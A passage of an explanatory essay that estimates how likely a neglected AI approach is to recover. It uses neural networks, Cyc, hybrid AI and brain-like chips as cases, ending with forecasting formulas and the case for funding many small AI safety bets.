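| Steady gains with scale | 2 of 2 | 3 of 18 | 2 in 5, or 40% |

Persistent advocates are very weak evidence that a neglected approach will succeed, because most failed approaches have them too. Lenat, for example, repeatedly predicted a breakthrough for Cyc that never came, according to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). A falling price is somewhat better evidence, but it is common among approaches that run on computers. Steady gains with scale are better evidence still, because they should be much rarer among failures.

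The same calculation works with odds, where a 10% chance is 1 to 9. In the table, steady gains are six times as common among recoveries (100% against 17%), so the odds become 6 to 9, or 40%. If the price is falling too, the odds double to 12 to 9, or 57%. This assumes the two features are independent, which they probably aren't, since researchers find it easier to demonstrate gains from an input that is getting cheaper. And with only two recoveries, one case can change the result considerably. If only one of the two had shown steady gains, the 40% would fall to 25%.

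The choice of list matters at least as much:

| List | Recovered | Starting chance | Chance with steady gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imagined list with many forgotten programmes | 1 of 50 | 2% | 11% |
| The example above | 2 of 20 | 10% | 40% |
| The seven real programmes | 1 of 7 | 14% | 50% |
| The seven, plus statistical methods | 2 of 8 | 25% | 67% |
| The seven, counting genetic programming as recovered | 2 of 7 | 29% | 71% |

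Statistical methods are arguably another example of an approach that AI neglected and later took up. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics or probability, and the field later moved towards both.

Neural networks could also arguably be left out, because their success prompted the question. None of the other six programmes clearly recovered. However, if the true rate were 10%, six programmes would produce no recoveries about half the time, so the list can't rule that rate out. All seven programmes are also famous, which probably makes recovery look more common than it is. If we know nothing else about an approach, 10% or less seems a reasonable starting estimate of its chance of recovery.

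### What could people have checked before 2012?

Neural networks showed four signs that a careful observer could have looked for:

1. **Results improve predictably with more data and computing.** Errors in pronouncing English fell by about 17% with each doubling of the training words. In 1993 the Bell Labs group correctly predicted how well a larger digit reader would do.
2. **The scarce input is getting cheaper.** The price of computing had been falling for decades, and by about 2004 the web had made photographs cheap too.
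3. **Small versions do real work.** Banks were using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s.
4. **Researchers can name the obstacle.** DARPA's panels blamed slow hardware in the late 1980s.

The signs were less clear at the time than they look in this list. Many researchers thought the obstacle was that training got stuck, and convolutional networks did badly on photographs until they had far more training examples. Somebody who checked for these signs in 2000 should have considered neural networks more likely to succeed than before, but would have had little basis for predicting AlexNet.

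The signs do rule out some of the failures. Expert systems did useful work in the 1980s, when the computer maker DEC used one to check customers' orders for missing parts. But they became harder to maintain as they grew, because a new rule could conflict with any of the old ones. Cyc failed on price because people wrote its facts by hand, and their time doesn't get cheaper as computers improve. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* credits Cyc with inspiring Google's Knowledge Graph, which holds more than 500 billion facts. Writing that many by hand, at eight minutes each, would take about 33 million person-years.

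Falling computer prices don't help every approach equally. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from new angles. These networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that have improved most.

Steady gains are more convincing when they continue past a point where critics said they would stop. Gwern noted in *2019 News* that neural networks had kept improving well beyond the sizes at which critics had expected trouble. Marcus suggested in 2022 that larger language models might already be approaching diminishing returns, but they have improved greatly since then.

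### Hybrid AI and brain-like chips

Hybrid AI does fairly well on these signs. Small versions clearly work. Scientific American mentions Stockfish, the best chess program, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowed moves, and AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves geometry problems from mathematics Olympiads. Symbolic methods can still win without a neural network. In a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, a purely symbolic program outscored the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1, according to Nautilus.

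Rules for systems like Cyc used to be scarce because people had to write them by hand, but language models can now write many of them. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat described asking GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about touching a blue object into Cyc's language. GPT-3's translation had the date touching the object. Later models are far better at writing formal languages, so the rules are getting easier to produce.

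Researchers can also name obstacles, though rather vaguely. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks hybrids need a "conductor" that decides how to combine the two parts in any subject. LeCun calls hybrid approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. A likely reason is that backpropagation needs a usable slope, which a logical rule lacks because it is either true or false. Widrow's units had the same problem in the 1960s. Logic tensor networks avoid it by giving statements a truth value between 0 and 1, an idea from fuzzy logic.

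There is weaker evidence that hybrid systems keep their advantage at scale. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher at MIT, built a system in which a neural network recognises objects and a symbolic program answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her system needs about 70,000, and still gets 92% right with 7,000. But built-in knowledge usually helps most when data are scarce, so a neural network with more data may catch up. In July 2025 general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics Olympiad without a separate symbolic program like AlphaGeometry's. Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, still thinks that adding hand-made symbols is "probably a mistake". A graph showing that a hybrid keeps its lead as both systems grow would be good evidence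 against his view.

It's also questionable whether hybrid AI is neglected. In a 2025 survey of members of the main American AI association, most respondents thought human-level AI would need symbolic methods as well as neural networks. The number of papers on hybrid AI has also risen sharply since about 2021. If a language model that writes and runs a program counts as a hybrid, hybrids are already in everyday use.

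Brain-like chips have a weaker case, at least as a route to more capable AI. Their advantage is that they use less energy, because they keep memory next to the circuits that calculate and their units send pulses only when something happens. Kudithipudi and colleagues show that the largest systems have grown from 520 units in Rosenblatt's perceptron to 5.2 billion in SpiNNaker2, a recent machine. But that growth doesn't show that larger systems work better, whereas neural networks had a graph of errors falling as the networks grew. To make a similar case for brain-like chips, somebody would have to show that a chip with ten times the units does its task better by a predictable amount.

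New designs are also expensive to try. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Kudithipudi and colleagues cite a forecast of a $557 million market for neuromorphic chips in 2026. Even if all of that went into development, it would pay for only about 7 to 18 designs a year. Some chips have reached the early commercial market, so small versions may be coming into practical use. However, the researchers say it is still hard to identify which features would make such systems better than ordinary AI chips, so they can't yet name the obstacle precisely.

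AlexNet needed only two graphics chips, which encourages supporters of brain-like chips. But those two chips were about as fast as the best supercomputer of 1997, and convolutional networks had by then been reading digits well for more than twenty years. Brain-like chips don't have a comparable record yet.

### Turning the signs into a forecast

The signs help to choose an approach, but they don't give a date. A rough forecast takes three steps:

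1. Estimate how much of the scarce input the approach needs.
2. Work out when one ordinary laboratory will be able to afford that much.
3. Add time for trial and error.

If the amount a laboratory can afford keeps doubling at a steady rate, the sum is

date = now + doubling time × log₂(amount needed ÷ amount affordable now) + time for trial and error

For AlexNet, the second step gives a date of about 2007, and the trial and error took five more years. But this calculation uses the amount of computing AlexNet turned out to need, which nobody knew beforehand.

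Jeff Dean's 1990 thesis shows how large the mistake can be. He had in mind a 64-fold increase in computing, which is six doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every 12 to 18 months, that takes six to nine years, so the forecast would have been 1996 to 1999. He now considers a millionfold increase necessary, which is about 20 doublings and gives 2010 to 2020.

A learning curve can give a better estimate. On the pronunciation task, cutting errors from 8% to 1% at the old rate of improvement would take about 11 doublings of the training words. That means about 40 million different words, far more than English has, so the forecast would have been that the network would never reach 1%, even on a bigger computer. But learning curves only help with tasks on which the approach already has some success.

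Another way is to look at animals. Langford estimates that the brain of a Portia spider, which can plan an hour-long hunt, is equivalent to 100 million stored numbers and a billion operations per second. As with the fly in DARPA's study, PCs have been fast enough since about 2000. Yet when Langford wrote, he wasn't sure that a model of any size could do what the spider does. An animal shows what is possible with a given amount of computing, but evolution found the animal's design by trial and error, and researchers' own trial and error has taken more than twenty years.

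Comparisons with animals don't always show precisely how much data a learner needs. By Langford's estimate, a person hears or reads about a billion tokens by the age of 31, roughly a ten-thousandth of what GPT-4 may have learned from. Including everything the person sees could bring the total to a trillion, about a tenth of the GPT-4 figure. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, which would take 10 to 15 years if the amount of data developers can afford doubles every 12 to 18 months.

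### Many small bets

If nobody can predict which neglected approach will succeed, funders could support a lot of them. AE Studio's *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (2023) makes this case for AI safety. AE Studio is a software consultancy that also does safety research, and its ideas include copying how brains produce empathy and training AI on signals from people's brains. It calculates that if 100 approaches each have a 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one of them is crucial is

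1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

With 1,000 such approaches, it is over 99%.

There is some evidence for spreading research money widely. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of 65 million papers and other works, which found that small teams more often overturn existing lines of work, while large teams more often develop them. They also describe the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. If expert reviewers can misjudge a finished paper, they probably can't rank many unfinished ideas very well.

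AE Studio's 63% is too optimistic, though. AE Studio acknowledges that the calculation assumes the approaches succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that ideas of this kind can work at all, and that, if they can, each approach has a 10% chance of succeeding. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 10%, and adding more approaches hardly raises it. The 1% is also a guess. If the true figure is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent approaches succeeds is 9.5%. In the discussion under the post, someone replying on AE Studio's side concedes that "some approaches are neglected for a good reason".

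Bets on neglected approaches can also be too small. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 full-time staff work on this programme. If they split their time evenly over 100 ideas, each idea would get less than one person-day a week. In the early 2000s, a hundred part-time projects would probably have done much less for neural networks than the few groups that kept working on them.

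*Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to AE Studio, accepts the case for betting on many approaches but argues for limiting the damage each could do. Research on neural networks in the 1990s could at worst have wasted money, but connecting AI to people's brains could give it new ways to manipulate them, a risk that AE Studio also recognises.

For most approaches, a sensible compromise is to fund several small groups for long enough to produce a learning curve, then spend more on those whose results improve steadily. This would have suited neural networks in 2000, but it's harder to do for AI safety. Researchers can count how many digits a network gets wrong, but as Lotfi and colleagues point out, they don't agree on how to measure whether an AI system is safe. Until they do, funders will have to rely more on judgement, because steady improvement on a particular measure may not mean that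 systems are getting safer.
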